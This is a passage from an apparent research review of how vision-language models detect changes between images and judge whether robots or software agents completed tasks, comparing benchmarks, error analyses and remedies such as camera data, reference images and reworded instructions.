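The benchmark has other limits. All its rooms are virtual, so the scores may not carry over to real photographs with blur, reflections and uneven light. It also shows four pictures, while most judges compare only two. They know which came first, so they don't have to find the odd one out, but they have no further views to confirm where things stood. Cao and colleagues also designed the distractors with the errors of five models in mind and tested Astra Pro only later, which may have lowered those five models' scores and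 widened Astra Pro's lead.

### Finding the inconsistent object in two views

Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, used two pictures per question. They started with three views of the same computer-generated room. They erased one object, such as a chair, from the second view, filled the gap with an inpainting program, and pasted in the same chair as it appears in the third view. The chair then has the right position and size but the wrong angle for the second view, so no unchanged room could produce both the first view and the altered second one.

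The model sees these two pictures, with the objects in the first labeled by letter, and has to name the object that doesn't fit. The task resembles the rotation questions in *Same Space or Not*, but with two views and a list of candidates. Across 615 pairs, people scored 84.8%, while the best model, GPT-5, scored 34.2%. Random guessing would score 7.9%. The models tested are at least a generation older than Astra Pro.

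More reasoning did not help. GPT-5 scored 34.2% at low reasoning effort, 31.4% at medium and 30.2% at high, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed between 28.9% and 29.4%. A model that has misread the angle in the picture probably can't correct it by thinking longer.

Pasting leaves traces, and a model might look for those instead of checking the geometry. Khangaonkar and colleagues therefore pasted the chair back into the second view unchanged, which leaves the traces but removes the inconsistency. They also tried the unedited second view. In both cases they counted how often the model still named the object they would have altered.

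| Model | Object at the wrong angle | Object pasted back unchanged | No editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low effort | 34.2% | 15.1% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium effort | 29.4% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.6% | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24.7% | 19.5% | 20.7% |

Traces of pasting made little difference, as the similar scores in the last two columns show. But even when nothing was wrong with the target object, the models named it much more often than the 7.9% expected by chance. Khangaonkar and colleagues suspect that the models favour the same sorts of objects as the selection rules did. So part of each score has nothing to do with detecting an inconsistency. The inconsistency itself added about 20 points for GPT-5 and only about 6 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen's published score is almost as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but most of it comes from objects Qwen would have named anyway.

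Different models failed on many of the same pairs but rarely chose the same wrong object. In *Same Space or Not*, errors concentrated on one picture because the designers had included it as a tempting wrong answer. Without such a distractor, the models' mistakes seem closer to scattered guesses.

### Whether models can tell how the camera moved

To discount the effect of the camera, a model needs to know roughly how the camera moved. Several tests measure this directly.

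VLM-SubtleBench, by Kim and colleagues, includes pairs of frames from videos shot with a moving camera. A typical question is whether the camera moved left or right. People answered 98% of these questions correctly, GPT-5-thinking, the best model, 68.5%, and GPT-4o 51.4%. Guessing would give 42.1%, and correcting for it lowers GPT-5-thinking's score to about 46%. These questions test whether a model can identify the direction of the camera's movement, so a model could fail them and still recognise that the scene hasn't changed, for example that a drawer has stayed shut.

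Kim and colleagues also drew shapes on a plain background and shifted all of them together, which looks the same as a camera moving the other way. GPT-4o did better with more shapes in the picture, whereas clutter had made missing or recounted shapes harder to spot. Here each additional shape is another clue that everything shifted together. The model still needed a large shift, about 27% of the picture's height, to answer reliably.

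Video models did worse in another study, even though video offers many more frames to compare. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) made clips of motionless scenes and simulated camera movement by shifting or enlarging the whole picture. The task was to identify whether the camera panned left or right, tilted up or down, or zoomed in or out. People got 98% of a sample of 50 clips right. The eight models scored between 13.7% (GPT-5-nano) and 24.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and guessing would give 16.7%.

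Four of the eight models scored below 16.7%, which Sethuraman and colleagues take as a sign of systematic bias. This is weaker evidence of bias than the low rotation scores in *Same Space or Not*, because the camera tests contain at most 500 clips, and a score of 13.7% on that many clips could still come from random guessing. The scores do show that most of these models extracted almost no information about the camera's movement.

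The team also used clips filmed from moving cars and asked whether the car changed lanes. The models' F1 scores ranged from 14% to 31%, while people were right on all 50 clips they were shown. Most of the models' errors were missed lane changes.

To find out where Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses the information, Sethuraman and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the direction of the camera's movement, out of four options, from the vectors at six stages of the model. The classifier at the visual encoder was right 39.3% of the time, and those at later stages were right 32% to 37% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. The researchers conclude that the encoder never properly registers the movement.

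A linear classifier finds only information present in a simple form, so the encoder's vectors may still record where each object is in each frame. A later layer could then compare these positions to work out the movement. The low accuracy at the later stages is more informative because it suggests that the language model did not make this comparison either. The team could run this test only on an open-weight model, so it doesn't show why closed models fail.

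### Telling the observer's motion from an object's

In these clips only the camera moves. When objects move as well, a model has to separate their motion from the camera's, as when a robot's arm carries the camera past a closing drawer. *DSI-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 943 videos and more than 1,700 multiple-choice questions about how the camera moved, how an object moved and how the distance or angle between them changed. The best VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 46.9%, compared with 25% for guessing.

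Gemini identified the camera's motion in 54.9% of cases when the scene was still, but in 40.4% when something in it moved. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, by contrast, did slightly better when something moved, though it still scored only 34.1% in those cases.

From the models' written reasoning, Zhang and colleagues identified three habits behind many of the errors:

- The models mixed up the two motions. In one video, the camera moves forward while a car drives from left to right, and a model reasoned that the camera must be moving left.
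- They took a camera turning on the spot for one moving sideways. Both bring new parts of the scene in from one side. But when a camera turns, near and far objects shift by about the same amount, whereas a sideways move shifts near objects more.
- They chose "forward" far more often than it was correct, in one case for statues that were not moving at all. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most people, animals and vehicles in the training videos move forward.

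The last habit also shows in a consistency test. Zhang and colleagues made a group of four versions of each video: the original, its mirror image, and each of those played backwards. A model passed a group only if it was right on at least three of the four. Gemini passed 27.1% of the groups. The paper's results table lists 0.05% for random guessing, but the correct rate with four options per question is 5.1%.

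Gemini correctly answered 44.8% of the questions about how an object moved while the camera was also moving. If its answers to the four versions of each question had been independent, it would have passed about 24% of the groups, but it passed only 18.2%. A preference for "forward" would have this effect, because playing a video backwards turns forward motion into backward motion. A model that always answers "forward" can be right on two of the four versions, but never on the three needed to pass.

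A specialised program, SpatialTrackerV2, did better on this test. It estimates the three-dimensional paths of the camera and of points on the objects, and Zhang and colleagues converted these paths into answers. Its accuracy of 42.4% was lower than Gemini's, but it passed 35.7% of the groups. The team helped it by correcting the outlines of the objects, and it could not answer questions about the direction an object faces. The result still suggests that explicit geometry makes answers more stable. A method from *DynTrace* (2026) gives a multimodal model a similar record of how objects move relative to the camera. Its largest gain on the benchmark came on questions about the relation between the objects and the camera.

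## Experiments that try to reduce the errors

Even a small gain from a remedy can help explain the errors. If a model misses that a drawer was closed between two photographs, but reports it once software has marked the spot, the model could recognise the change but had failed to find it. Most of the experiments below kept the model and the questions the same and changed one thing, such as the image format or the instructions. The others retrained the model.

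### Joining, subtracting and marking the images

Kim and colleagues tried seven variations on their VLM-SubtleBench questions with GPT-5-main, a version of GPT-5 that does not reason at length before it answers. In the baseline, the model received two separate images and answered with a single letter.

| What the model received or had to do | All questions | Something added or missing | Position | Number of things | Image quality |
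|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate images (baseline) | 71.3% | 75.4% | 50.1% | 72.6% | 84.5% |
| Both images joined into one picture | 68.2% | 75.5% | 44.6% | 64.8% | 81.2% |
| A grid drawn over both images | 70.6% | 75.8% | 51.0% | 72.5% | 82.6% |
| An extra image that blends the two | 70.2% | 76.1% | 53.6% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
| An extra image that subtracts one from the other | 71.2% | 78.0% | 55.4% | 69.8% | 80.1% |
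| Extra copies with changed regions boxed | 71.5% | 86.5% | 54.9% | 74.3% | 77.8% |
| Explain the difference, then answer | 73.1% | 80.2% | 51.6% | 75.8% | 86.1% |
| Describe the differences in one step, answer in the next | 71.0% | 81.3% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 83.5% |

With about 11,700 questions, a difference of a few tenths of a point in the first column could easily be due to chance, so the subtraction image and the boxes had no clear effect overall. However, they helped on some types of question and hurt on others.

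Joining the images side by side lowered accuracy on nine of the ten types. It also lowered the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy on added or missing objects, from 81.7% to 67.5%. If separate encoding were the main cause of the errors, joining the images should have raised accuracy, because the encoder then receives both at once. These results are only weak evidence against that explanation, because the encoder may never have learned to compare two halves of one picture, and because software may shrink a wide picture until small details disappear.

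To make the subtraction image, Kim and colleagues took the difference in colour at each pixel, averaged it over the three colour channels and ignored its sign. If G is the result for one pixel, its brightness in the new image is

S = 255 × G / (largest G anywhere in the picture).

Suppose a drawer front darkens by 40 levels and nothing else changes. In a difference image scaled so that the largest change is 255, the drawer front appears at full brightness on a black background, which helps the model locate the change. If the camera also moves slightly, the bright edge of a window may land on a dark wall and differ by 200 levels. The edge then appears at 255, and the drawer front drops to 51, among the outlines of everything else in the room.

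The program uses the same pixel differences to place the boxes. It selects the 10% of pixels that differ most, groups them into clusters, draws boxes around up to three of the largest clusters and dims the rest of the picture. The model also receives the original images. This method raised GPT-5-main's accuracy on added or missing objects by 11 points. More than half of those questions use drawn shapes on a plain background, where one shape appears or vanishes and everything else stays in place, so a box usually marks the shape that changed.

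The questions about image quality use frames from different moments of a video. People and objects move between the frames and the brightness varies, so the boxes often land in the wrong place. Boxes lowered GPT-5-main's accuracy on these questions by almost seven points, and the subtraction image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's by 15 points. The subtraction image also omits the sign of each difference, so it can show that two frames differ, but not which one is blurred or whether a drawer opened or closed.

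On questions about how the camera had moved, subtraction raised GPT-5-main's accuracy slightly, from 57.5% to 60.0%, perhaps because doubled outlines reveal the shift. It lowered Qwen's from 56.2% to 49.9%. Neither result shows whether subtraction helps a model find a changed object after the camera has moved. The pixel-subtracting model's poor scores on CLEVR-Change suggest that it would not.

Both techniques could also cause false alarms. The program boxes the pixels that differ most, however small the difference, so it could box a drawer that nobody touched if the light changed slightly. VLM-SubtleBench cannot measure this effect because its questions always presuppose a difference.

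### Reasoning before answering

The simplest and most effective change in the table was to make GPT-5-main explain the key difference before it chose a letter, which raised its accuracy from 71.3% to 73.1%. Kim and colleagues write that accuracy improved on nine of the ten types, but their figures show eight, with small losses on emotions and camera movement. Accuracy on questions about colour and size rose from 72.9% to 76.5%, although these questions seem to depend more on perception than on reasoning.

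Kim and colleagues report a slight improvement for Qwen2.5-VL-72B too, but its accuracy fell on six of the ten types and rose on only three, and the simple average over all ten fell by about a point.

DiffSpot allows a similar comparison, because Zhang and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL, each with and without written reasoning, on the same web pages and with the same prompt. The larger model found 5.1% of the 3,900 changes without reasoning and 19.3% with it, a gain of about 550 changes, and raised six more false alarms on 500 unchanged pairs. If reasoning had only made the model more willing to guess, false alarms should have risen much more. With reasoning, the smaller model found about 16 more changes and raised 21 more false alarms. But the versions with and without reasoning are separate models, so other differences in their training may also have contributed.

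A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps a capable model use evidence it already has but cannot recover detail it never extracted. Consistent with this, GPT-5's score on the altered-object task by Khangaonkar and colleagues did not rise with more reasoning effort.

### Describing first and judging afterwards

The last row of the table for GPT-5-main shows the results of a two-step test. The model first described the differences, then answered the question when given that description along with the images. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 71.0%. Kim and colleagues found that the model often reported "no difference" in the first step and then chose a wrong answer. It still had both images in the second step and could have corrected the mistake, but it tended to follow its description.

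In another test, on three types of question, GPT-5-main described each picture separately and then compared the two descriptions without seeing the pictures again. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 63.2% on added or missing objects, and from 92.7% to 87.8% on emotions. A description of one picture may leave out a small object that matters only in the comparison. Accuracy on image quality barely changed (84.5% and 84.6%), probably because the model had rated each picture from 1 to 10, and two ratings are easy to compare.

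Descriptions written without knowledge of the question can have an advantage when the question misleads the model. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied models that score a robot's progress on a task so that the robot can learn from the scores. They asked GPT-5.3 to score a video of a robot "unfolding the shirt", but the robot was folding it. Without pointing out the mismatch, the model wrote a program that gave higher scores to frames that differed more from the previous one, which rewards any movement.

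Describe & Assess (D&A) splits the job of scoring a robot video into two model calls. In the first call, the model describes what the robot did without being given the instruction. In the second, the model is given the instruction and the description but not the video. It writes down what success would look like, for example that the drawer front is level with the cabinet, and scores each moment against that criterion.

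Memmel and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately with Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used a form of Kendall's tau to measure how well the final scores rank good, mediocre and failed attempts. It runs from −1 for a fully reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

| Method | Agreement with the true ranking |
|---|---|
| Score the video directly | 0.486 |
| State a success criterion, then score the video | 0.561 |
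| Success criterion, with description and scoring separated | 0.457 |
| The same, with a list of objects to mention in the description | 0.626 |

Separating the description from the judgment lowered the scores until the researchers added a list of objects. A model that hasn't been told the task may write that "the arm reached towards the cabinet and withdrew" and never mention the drawer, which leaves the second call with nothing to judge. Kim and colleagues found the same weakness when they removed the images. The list comes from another call, and it includes irrelevant objects as well as relevant ones so that it doesn't reveal the goal. The text accompanying these results reports larger gains than the table does, 0.18 for the criterion and 0.26 for the full method.

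The second test, which Memmel and colleagues built themselves, has only 54 recordings of 14 tasks. On it, D&A with Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.67, which was 0.23 higher than direct scoring with a single call. In one task, a robot has to press the enter key, and only a small change on the screen shows whether it did. D&A gave a high score to a success and a low score to a similar-looking failure, while direct scoring rated both highly. D&A improved less on direct scoring with GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model.

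The method reduces one cause of hallucinated success, which is that a description can follow the instruction instead of the images. It can't recover details that the description leaves out, and Memmel and colleagues name precise positions and distances as a weak point. A drawer that stops a centimetre short of closing is one example.

### Telling the model where the camera was

Cao and colleagues tried six kinds of help on 100 questions from *Same Space or Not*, in which a model has to find the one picture of a room that conflicts with three others. All but one of the experiments used GPT-6 Astra Pro.

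| Help given | Right picture | Right picture with a valid explanation | Right on moved objects (20 questions) | Right on rotated objects (18 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (answers from the main test) | 24% | 12% | 10% | 11% |
| A strategy for comparing the views | 40% | 23% | 20% | 17% |
| The strategy, plus an order to describe the room first | 37% | 29% | 20% | 22% |
| A list of the six possible kinds of edit | 44% | 32% | 30% | 17% |
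| The strategy and the list | 48% | 34% | 25% | 22% |
| Software for building a 3D model of the room | 47% | 34% | 15% | 17% |
| The strategy and the true camera data | 61% | 48% | 70% | 39% |

The strategy was for the model to use fixed landmarks as reference points, match each object by its surroundings, and treat an object as missing only if its place was in view. The camera data came from the program that rendered the rooms and gave the camera's exact position, direction and lens for each picture.

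The jump from 24% to 61% overstates the benefit. Cao and colleagues chose the 100 questions partly by Astra Pro's answers in the main test, so that it had got exactly 24 right, and they did not run the baseline again. Astra Pro would be expected to score about 54% on questions with this mix of edits, based on its results on the full benchmark. The selection therefore favoured questions it had got wrong, and it might have got some of them right on a second attempt without any help. The scores from 37% to 48% are all below 54%, so they aren't good evidence that the instructions or the 3D software helped.

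In a fairer test of the camera data, Cao and colleagues ran the strategy with and without it on the same questions. The data raised accuracy from 40% to 61% and valid explanations from 23% to 48%. Almost half of the gain in accuracy came from moved objects, where Astra Pro went from four right answers out of 20 to 14, all with valid explanations. That 70% accuracy is far above the 27% it scored on moved objects in the full benchmark.

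This suggests that the model's main difficulty with moved objects is working out where the camera was. Once it has that information, it can tell a displaced chair from a shifted viewpoint. The results for 3D reconstruction fit this explanation. When GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, had to estimate the layout and camera positions from the pictures alone, it got 9 of the 12 removed objects right but only 3 of the 20 moved ones. Rotated objects remained hard even with the true camera data, so the camera's position is not the only obstacle to detecting them.

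A robot with a camera on its arm can calculate the camera's position from the arm's joint angles, so it could supply similar data to a judge. However, the experiment used exact values, and real measurements contain small errors.

### Showing the judge a finished example

A judge may also fail because it doesn't know what the finished task should look like. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that had to turn a faucet handle. For each of 20 images, the judge had to say whether the robot had completed the task. The robot had succeeded in half of them. In the rest, its arm was in nearly the same pose as in a successful attempt, but the faucet was untouched.

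Given only a description of the task, the judge was right 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues then added two reference images, taken before and after a successful attempt, and prompted the judge to work out how they differed and which state the new image matched. Its accuracy rose to 100%. Evidently the judge could already see the handle well enough but had lacked a reference to compare it with.

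The evidence is limited to 20 images of a single task. One pass through 20 images cannot produce a score of 42%, so that figure may be an average over several runs. The good result also did not carry over to images where the robot's arm was in a different pose from the reference. On 20 such images, with nothing blocking the view of the faucet, the judge recognised only two of ten successes and eight of ten failures. It answered "not completed" for eight images in each group, so its verdicts were unrelated to the state of the faucet.

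The judge seems to have compared the arm, the most conspicuous thing in the pictures. For most of their other tasks, Liu and colleagues told the judge to ignore the arm's position, but the faucet prompts lack that instruction. It is unknown whether the instruction would have solved the problem.

One solution is to have a separate program compare every frame of an attempt with images of a successful outcome and send the judge the most similar frame. On the three tasks where this was measured, it gave more accurate verdicts than sending the last frame, in which the arm may hide the object or have moved on. For a real drawer, a similar precaution would be to return the arm to the same resting place before each photograph, including those in the reference pair.

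### Training on pairs with known differences

Extra training reduced some kinds of error much more than others. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, on 1,277 questions kept separate from the VLM-SubtleBench test. Its overall accuracy on the test rose from 59.4% to 69.5%, above the 65.4% of the larger 72B version without this training. Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 77.0% on questions about the number of objects, and from 70.9% to 85.9% on image quality, slightly above GPT-5-thinking. Accuracy on the order of events barely improved, from 50.2% to 52.5%, where guessing gives 50%.

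Such large gains from so few examples suggest that the model already had much of the ability it needed before this training, and learned how to apply it to these questions. But the training and test questions come from the same sources and follow the same templates, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the test.

In *Same Space or Not*, Cao and colleagues trained the same model on 700 questions and tested it on 201 others set in different rooms. They compared training on the right answers alone with training that also included explanations of what had changed and which views showed it.

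| Training | All 201 questions | Moved objects | Rotated objects | Replaced or recoloured objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 23.5% | 23.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers only | 33.3% | 31.4% | 32.8% | 15.0% |
| Answers and explanations | 41.8% | 31.4% | 58.2% | 15.0% |

Cao and colleagues left the visual encoder unchanged and trained only a small set of added parameters in the language model. The encoder's output must therefore have contained some information, at least about rotations, that the language model had not been using, unless the model learned patterns in how the team built its questions, for example that the most tempting picture is usually the wrong one.

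Adding explanations to the training produced 17 more right answers than training with answers alone, and rotations account for all of that net gain. The advantage could still be chance (p = 0.064), because Cao and colleagues trained each version only once. Choosing the letter B every time would score 29.4% on these questions, so the answers-only score is less impressive than it looks. When each question was shown in four different orders, the model trained with explanations averaged 38.9% accuracy across the orders but was right in all four for only 11.9% of the questions.

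In *Hallucination at a Glance*, Bai, Fan and colleagues (2025) built a training set of over 50,000 examples covering 11 kinds of edit. They used an image editor to make small changes to photographs and generated matching captions. They argue that ordinary training data rarely contains two nearly identical images with captions that state the difference, so models never learn how a small visual change should alter the caption.

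They also added a term to the training objective that encourages the encoder to produce similar vectors for similar images. This is meant to stop a small edit from disturbing the whole representation, but it could make comparison harder, because the model can detect the edit only if the vectors differ somewhere.

Jiao and colleagues' Img-Diff dataset serves the same purpose, with pairs in which an object has been replaced or removed. They also trained their models on captions from Spot-the-Diff, so the scores on that benchmark don't show how much the Img-Diff pairs helped.

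### Whether the gains carry over to other tests

A model that improves only on questions like those in its training is of little use as a judge in a new setting. Kim and colleagues checked whether their trained model had improved more broadly by using two other tests, one on defects in factory products and one on changes in aerial photographs. As a control, they trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same number of questions from MLLM-CompBench, an older test with more obvious differences.

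| Test | No extra training | Trained on VLM-SubtleBench | Trained on MLLM-CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory defects | 65.0% | 69.6% | 66.3% |
| Aerial photographs | 34.4% | 35.5% | 32.2% |

The ten-point gain on VLM-SubtleBench shrank to less than five points on factory defects. The control gained only 1.3 points there, so most of the improvement probably came from training on subtle differences rather than from extra training in general. The gain of 1.1 points on aerial photographs is about eight of 723 questions and could easily be due to chance. VLM-SubtleBench contains factory and aerial pictures, so the model had already been trained on both subjects.

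Bai and colleagues report that their training made models better at detecting differences than strong alternatives, including GPT-4o, and also improved ordinary captioning and answers to questions about single images. Their difference test has 165 questions made with the same editing process as the training data and 35 based on unedited photographs. Only those 35 test whether the skill extends beyond differences made by that process, and with so few, each answer changes the score on them by almost three percentage points.

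Cao and colleagues tested their trained models on new rooms, but only with their own type of question. *VLMs Need Words* provides better evidence of transfer between unlike tasks. In that study, training a small model to match squiggles improved its descriptions of rendered scenes.

Training on VLM-SubtleBench or *Same Space or Not* could make a model better at naming changes but also more likely to report one where there is none, such as in two photographs of an untouched drawer. Every question in both involves a real difference, so the model gets no practice at answering that nothing changed. Testing it on unchanged pairs before and after training would show whether false alarms increase.

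## Models observed judging robots, screens and edited images

A model acting as a judge has to compare images correctly and know what result the task calls for, and the camera has to show whether that result came about. A wrong verdict can come from a failure in any of these three, and the remedies differ. For example, a better camera angle won't help a model that has misunderstood the task.

### Progress and setbacks on real robots

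*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots. Nineteen are reward models, which score a robot's behaviour so that a learning program can reinforce whatever scores well. Seven are general-purpose VLMs, and one is a decision model that returns probabilities instead of text.

The robots attempted 52 tasks under learned control programs, so the failures arose naturally. Annotators marked each moment when the robot completed, failed or undid part of a task. Software then turned the marks into a score that drops if, for example, the robot knocks over a shelf after putting a book on it.

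In one of the two test formats, the VLM received the task instruction and two frames taken one second apart, labelled "before" and "after", and had to say whether the task had moved closer to completion or further from it. In the other, it received the whole video at one frame per second and gave every frame a completion score from 0 to 100. Liang and colleagues checked whether these scores rose and fell at the right moments. The true score changed on 17,381 of the one-second steps, and 1,702 of these changes were setbacks.

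| Model | Setbacks recognised, from pairs | "Setback" answers that were right, from pairs | Setbacks recognised, from whole videos | "Setback" answers that were right, from whole videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.5% | 32.6% | 24.4% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38.4% | 28.7% | 19.6% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33.1% | 26.4% | 23.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 46.6% | 12.3% | 17.6% | 44.2% |
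| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 46.4% | 14.5% | 7.5% | 32.2% |

The pair format allowed only two answers, so a model that failed to recognise a setback reported progress instead. GPT-6.1 Sol reported about 65% of the setbacks as progress, but only 8% of the advances as setbacks. Its answers were still much better than random. It answered "setback" on about 11% of all steps and caught 35.5% of the setbacks, while random answers at the same rate would have caught about 11%.

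When shown the whole video, the models recognised fewer setbacks but raised far fewer false alarms. The surrounding frames may help a model ignore brief changes, whether they matter or not. The whole-video format also let a model give two frames the same score, which the pair format did not allow.

The way the team built the true score probably makes the models look worse than they are. About half of the setbacks mark the end of a failed attempt, because the labelling software gives the robot temporary credit during an attempt and withdraws it if the attempt fails. If a gripper closes on air, the frames just before and after may look almost the same. Another 41% of the setbacks followed a drop or a failed release, which usually changes the picture more. In both formats, every VLM's rate of reporting setbacks was at least 10 percentage points higher after these events than overall. This fits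 the pattern in DiffSpot, where models found large edits more easily than small ones.

In one video, a robot failed three times to put a flower in a vase, then got two flowers to stay in, half of what the task required. Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score whenever the arm was carrying a flower and lowered the score when the arm no longer carried one, whether or not the flower had stayed in the vase. Its final score was close to zero. It seems to have tracked the arm instead of the flowers, much as the judge did in the faucet experiment by Liu and colleagues. Two reward models, VLAC-Cut and PRIMO-R1, raised their scores through every failure. Both versions of Robo-Dopamine, a reward model that compares earlier and later states, lowered their scores after each failure and finished near the correct score.

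### The right movement with the wrong result

In another video, a robot released a product into the wrong basket. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna kept raising their scores, and Opus ended at full completion. Several reward models briefly lowered their scores at the release and then raised them again, and only VLAC-Cut ended near zero.

This error was common in the step-by-step judgements. The videos contain 54 setbacks that follow a placement at a wrong destination. The VLMs recognised between 4% and 35% of them from pairs of frames, and at most 6% from whole videos. No VLM reported setbacks much more often after a wrong placement than on other steps.

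The error probably doesn't come from a failure to compare the images. A model can see that the product moved from the gripper to a basket and still give the wrong verdict if it doesn't check which basket the instruction named. The view from the camera on the robot's wrist may also have contributed in this example. This error can't occur on DiffSpot and similar tests, because the model only has to say what changed, without judging whether it was the change someone wanted.

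The final scores were more reliable. Liang and colleagues counted how many of 34 failed attempts, in which the robot produced the wrong result or none at all, ended with a score as high as the median completed attempt at the same task. GPT-6.1 Sol gave such a score to 6% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 to 12%, compared with 72% for VLAC-8B, a model built for robots. The threshold is lenient, though, because a failure that scores 95 doesn't count as an error if completed attempts typically score 100.

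The wording of the task can also cause a VLM to report success falsely. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on an assembly task using only a VLM's verdicts as rewards. The rewards rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The VLM reported success too early, in some tasks as soon as the robot picked up the object, and the learning program reinforced whatever actions led to a reward.

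Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the judge unchanged and has a second VLM rewrite its instruction. The team cuts a few successful demonstrations into clips that all start at the beginning but stop at different moments, so that most show an unfinished task. It keeps a new wording only if it raises

score = (share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted).

Because the weight is small, false successes lower the score much more than missed ones do. An instruction that leads the judge to reject everything therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The search can get stuck on such an instruction, so the team runs the search several times from different starting points and keeps the best result.

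The new instructions made the verdicts more accurate and improved the robots' learning. Because the judge and the images stayed the same, the original wording must have caused at least some of the errors. The method probably helps less with the basket problem, because clips of successful demonstrations show unfinished tasks but never a product in the wrong basket.

### What one camera does not show

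In one of the videos that Liang and colleagues used, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed the drawer. The front camera showed every step. The wrist camera faced the front of the drawer and never showed the bottle opener going in. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 out of 1 from the front view and 0.04 from the wrist view.

The low score is wrong about the task but reasonable given the picture. The score alone can't be used to distinguish a robot that failed from a camera that didn't capture the result. Such incomplete views are common. Annotators judged that 374 of the 1,117 videos showed only part of the necessary evidence and that 28 showed too little to judge the task. When the team compared clear and poor views of the same events, 24 of 26 judges did worse on the poor ones.

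Liang and colleagues conclude that no judge signals when the decisive view is missing. This is partly a result of the test, because none of its formats let a judge answer that the view was missing. When comparing pairs of frames, the VLMs had to choose a direction even if the evidence was ambiguous. On 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven VLMs reported progress on 55% to 99% of the steps. When the same models scored whole videos and could leave a score unchanged, they reported progress on at most 7.2% of steps. The instructions seem to have had a similar effect in the controlled tests, where models reported more nonexistent differences when the prompt implied that there were some.

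Extra camera views helped some judges. With three simultaneous views of each moment in 205 clips, GPT-6.1 Sol raised its F1 on setbacks from 0.35 to 0.51. It also did better than a majority vote over its answers to the three separate views, so it was combining information from them. In *Same Space or Not*, by contrast, models struggled to combine views of a room. That task also requires the model to work out whether one of the views shows an altered scene, whereas a robot's cameras all record the same moment.

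### Events that did not happen

Models sometimes judge a failed attempt to be a success because they describe an event that is not in the video. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports three clear errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data. The model had to score each attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

- A robot was supposed to pull a drawer out, but its gripper slipped to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed closed. The model gave the attempt 5.
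- In another attempt, the robot did open the drawer, and the model gave it 2.
- A robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel. The video ended with the gripper still holding the toy above the towel, and the model gave the attempt 5.

The researchers then asked the model to describe each video in detail. For the closed drawer, it wrote that the gripper's fingers closed around the handle and that the arm dragged the box backwards. For the toy, it described the gripper "placing the toy onto the cloth". The model hallucinated both changes, and it did not take them from the instruction, because the prompt did not mention the task. Separating description from assessment, as Memmel and colleagues did, would not have prevented these errors.

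For the open drawer, the model's description ended with the gripper in front of the handle, "appearing ready to grasp". Lee and colleagues think the model fails to track events late in a video. It may also have received too few frames from the end. In the toy example, a figure caption in the paper describes the toy as "obviously hovering", but the text describes the final frame as ambiguous, so a second camera might have helped there too.

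These examples come from a larger project whose test, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 videos of 14 types of robot. Most of the source recordings show successful demonstrations, so the team created many of the failures by pairing a video with a different instruction or cutting it short. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a failure when paired with an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf.

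Among the 20 existing VLMs, GPT-5 mini's scores were closest to the correct ones, with an average error of 0.69 points. GPT-5 was off by 0.81, Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91. GPT-5 mini had helped to create and check the labels, which may have favoured it. Error also varied widely between sources. GPT-5's was 0.28 on one set of robot videos and 1.37 on another, so a judge that works on one robot may not work on the next. The average error doesn't show whether a model's scores tend to be too high or too low.

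### Checking whether a software agent's action worked

Screens avoid several of these problems because the viewpoint is fixed and the screenshots are sharp. Even so, according to *Don't Act Blindly* (2026), earlier software agents typically assumed that each action had worked and dealt with failures only indirectly, by revising their plans. The paper's agent, VeriGUI, checks after each action whether the expected change appeared on the screen.

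The best evidence on how well VLMs judge screens comes from *WindowsWorld* (2026), which tests agents that work across several desktop programs. The researchers had Qwen3-VL-Plus decide whether agents had reached 518 intermediate goals in 100 tasks, and compared its verdicts with those of two human annotators. Cohen's kappa was 0.87 for the intermediate goals and 0.83 for the final verdicts. For a yes-or-no question, a kappa of 0.87 means the judge and the annotators disagreed on at most about 7% of the goals, or roughly 35 of the 518.

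That is much better than VLMs did on DiffSpot, where Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct, a model from the same family, found only 5.1% of the changes. Missed changes are probably much rarer in this kind of work because the judge in *WindowsWorld* had a specific goal to check, and because reaching a goal in a desktop program usually changes more than the spacing of a few lines. Kappa combines wrong acceptances with wrong rejections, so it doesn't show which is more frequent.

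The remaining errors came more from what was visible than from how the model compared images. The judge accepted some failed attempts because the record of the agent's actions suggested success while another window covered the evidence. It rejected some successful ones because the agent had reached the goal briefly and then minimised or switched the window. A test that gives the model one clean "before" image and one clean "after" image would not produce either error.

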